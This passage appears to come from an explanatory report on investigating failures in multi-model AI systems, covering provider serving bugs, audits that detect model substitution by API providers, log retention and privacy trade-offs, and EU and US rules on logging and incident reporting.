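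| Wrongly configured servers that corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
| A compiler fault in the step that finds the most likely next tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. The routing error began on 5 August and became more frequent from 29 August, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic said detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate the bugs. But the faults were in routing, server settings and a compiler, so only Anthropic could confirm them.

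A multi-model system makes many calls, and each is another chance to meet such a bug. If a run had made six calls to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and each had an independent 16% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one did would have been:

```
1 - (1 - 0.16)^6 ≈ 0.65
```

The true figure was probably lower because the routing was "sticky" (*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). A user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, which concentrated the errors in fewer runs. The trace of an affected run would have shown the right model name and no error.

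Replaying the run after the repair could also mislead the developer, because a corrected prompt would seem to have fixed a failure that the bug caused. Re-runs with the original prompt would also succeed, which would expose the mistake but wouldn't show that a server was at fault.

### A similar case in 2026

In March and April 2026, users of the coding agent Claude Code complained that it had become less intelligent, forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traces the complaints to three causes, this time all changes to the product around the model:

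- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, so that users wouldn't have to wait as long. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn, so Claude kept losing its reasons for what it was doing. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
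- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. It removed this on 20 April, after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic had announced the first change in the product, but most of the problem was still hard to recognise. Each change affected different users at different times. The company's own tests didn't reproduce the problem at first, partly because an unrelated change hid the deletion bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic investigated that bug for more than a week before confirming its cause. It credits users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

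In this case, a customer could have found much of the evidence without Anthropic's help. Claude Code's requests to the model included the reasoning level, the instruction to delete old reasoning and the system prompt. A program that saved those requests in full, like the one that recorded the runs in TraceElephant, would have captured all three changes. It would have missed the 2025 faults, because those occurred after requests reached Anthropic's servers.

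Providers sometimes explain failures that customers could not have diagnosed themselves. On 4 March 2026, customers of OpenAI's API saw errors and delays for about half an hour. OpenAI later explained that an internal scheduling system had carried out a large batch of queued actions at once, which reduced the capacity available to its models. A customer's spans would have recorded the errors but not their cause.

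### Can a customer detect a substituted model?

A dishonest provider might advertise a large model but answer some requests with a cheaper one. Researchers have developed tests that look for this substitution using only the text the model returns. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways to hide it. The provider can mix the two models' answers at random, use the real model when it recognises test questions, or use a compressed copy of the advertised model, whose answers are very similar.

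Later tests are designed to be harder for providers to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this with a test that needs only one request per prompt and works with ordinary questions.

*API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that substitute another model for only a small share of requests. The auditor sends 200 prompts and measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Differences in an honest provider's settings, such as temperature, tend to shift all the scores together. A provider that swaps models for 10% of requests adds about 20 unusual replies to an otherwise normal batch. One audit costs less than $0.16 in request charges and takes a few minutes of computing.

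The researchers tested 26 honest services, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a provider substituted 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. That is a good result for such a cheap test, but an alarm is weak evidence if cheating is rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 services substitute 10% of their answers:

```
cheating services flagged  = 50 × 0.69   ≈ 35
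honest services flagged    = 950 × 0.069 ≈ 66  (at most)
share of alarms that are right ≈ 35 / 101 ≈ 35%
```

Auditing flagged services again would remove many false alarms, though an honest service with unusual settings might fail twice. The auditor presumably needs a copy of the advertised model to score the replies, so the method suits open-weight models best. A serving bug like Anthropic's could also make replies look unusual, so an alarm doesn't prove that the provider cheated.

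The bigger limitation for an investigator with one wrong report is that partial substitution "is invisible in any single response". A test could give the investment firm reason to suspect its router, but the firm would need the router's log to show that a substitute had written the checker's approval.

### Retention and privacy

The router's or provider's log may no longer exist when the firm asks for it. Many companies don't want a provider to keep their prompts, which can contain customers' personal data or business plans. Some therefore negotiate zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or replies after answering.

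Anthropic limited this option in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and replies for its most capable models, including Fable 5, for 30 days. This applies even to most customers with zero-retention contracts, although some can still use Fable without retention. Anthropic retains the data for safety reasons, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. Existing zero-retention terms still apply to its other models.

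Which company holds the stored text depends on where the customer bought the model. The text stays with Amazon if the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and with Google if the customer uses it through Google's agent platform. An investigator who asks only Anthropic might wrongly conclude that no copy exists.

Thirty days is also a short time for an investigation. If an investor questions the revenue report after six weeks, Anthropic will normally have deleted its copy, and a trace with LangSmith's basic 14-day retention will have expired too. With zero retention, the provider has no copy to compare with the firm's log, so the kind of check Dai and colleagues made is impossible.

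Operators can reduce the privacy risk by redacting personal details before they save a trace, but redaction can also remove evidence. In the revenue example, software that strips out dates would delete the year from every prompt, so the investigator could no longer tell whether the coordinator had left it out.

Companies can compare hashes without showing each other the text, but anyone can guess a short text, such as "revenue for 2025", and check whether its hash matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, but then both companies need the key. Hashes also don't help someone who needs to read the message to find the mistake.

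Trade secrets cause similar conflicts. The researcher's operator may regard its prompts as its main asset, and a company that runs a router may not want to reveal how it chooses between providers. Model makers already withhold raw reasoning for a similar reason. OpenAI may have had a good reason not to describe its account checks, since details could help people evade them, but as a result honest subscribers could not find out why they had lost access.

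### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on logs, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. An assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan would probably count as high-risk, but the revenue system probably wouldn't.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
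| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must do the same with the logs under their control | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and investigate them | 2 August 2026 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories with the most capable models include a root-cause analysis in serious-incident reports | Voluntary |
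| California SB 53 | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must report them within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must undergo annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

The logging rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the two new dates.

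Article 73 keeps the default date of 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, has no exception for the chapter that contains it. But the article concerns only high-risk systems, and the section that defines those has been postponed, so companies may have little to report under it until December 2027. Once the article takes full effect, it will also protect evidence, because a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes.

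Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't explicitly require them to include prompts or replies. Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs under a company's own control. If the firm's system were high-risk, the firm would have to keep its own logs for six months, but these articles wouldn't require it to obtain the router's.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about causes. Its root-cause analysis covers the model outputs that contributed to an incident, the inputs that led to those outputs and any safeguards that failed. A model provider can describe these for its own model, but if a system uses models from three providers, it would need the other companies' records to explain the whole failure.

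The American state laws concern much more serious events than a wrong revenue report. California's law, for example, defines a critical safety incident to include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. These laws apply to the developer of the model, not to every company whose tools or agents contributed to a failure.

The EU, California and New York rules don't require traces that investigators can join across companies, and the Illinois audits examine individual developers. The closest provision is Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Such an agreement could include a shared trace ID, but the article doesn't mention one. Article 25 starts to apply only when the other postponed rules do.

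A common logging standard could make such agreements easier to write. ISO/IEC 24970 will define what AI systems should be able to log and a shared way of describing events. It had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026 (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026), and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists it as a final draft. The European version is planned for June 2027 (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*), and a companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is due in May 2027. If both arrive on time, companies will have about six months to adopt them before the first high-risk rules apply. Even with a shared format, companies will still need a common ID to match entries across their logs.

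### Shared IDs and access for investigators

A trace ID is easy to share because a `traceparent` value is only 55 characters long, and each company can keep its own text private until an investigator needs it. The companies that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had to match their records through stolen credentials instead of a shared ID, and most failures don't leave such a useful clue.

Customers can get some of the benefit without waiting for a common system. Anthropic's responses contain a message ID, and the ChatGPT subscriber who wrote to OpenAI quoted a request ID. If the investment firm saves these IDs in its spans, it can later ask a provider about a specific call. A router may replace the provider's ID with its own, so the firm should ask for both.

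The cost objection is stronger for the text than for the ID. Agents reread their histories at every step, so complete inputs take up far more space than spans with only names and times. Keeping them for six months also gives thieves more to steal. Companies could delete the full text after a few weeks, except for runs that someone has questioned, but silent failures may surface after the text is gone.

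If a shared ID stayed the same across many of a customer's tasks, a tool vendor and a model provider could also combine their records and learn what the customer was working on. Using a new random ID for each run reduces this risk, but it doesn't protect the content of the run once the companies open their records.

Outside investigators therefore need limited access. Under Anthropic's rules for its own staff, only a small group of approved reviewers can read stored conversations, and a log they can't alter records each access. Eligible customers can receive a record of this access, according to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*. An independent investigator could work under similar rules, reading only the records with the relevant trace ID and reporting the cause of the failure without publishing anyone's prompts.

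Liability is probably the hardest objection to overcome, because a company that keeps detailed records may be giving its opponents evidence to use in court. If the data vendor can show which figure it returned and the router's operator has kept no records, investigators may find the vendor's mistake and never learn about the router's. Companies would then have a reason to keep fewer records.

A contract can reduce that incentive by stating what each company must keep, for how long, and what happens if the record is missing. For example, if the company running a router can't show which model answered, the contract could treat the router as having switched models. The firm may be able to negotiate this with a small supplier. It has much less influence over a large model provider, so it should save every request to that provider and every reply itself.
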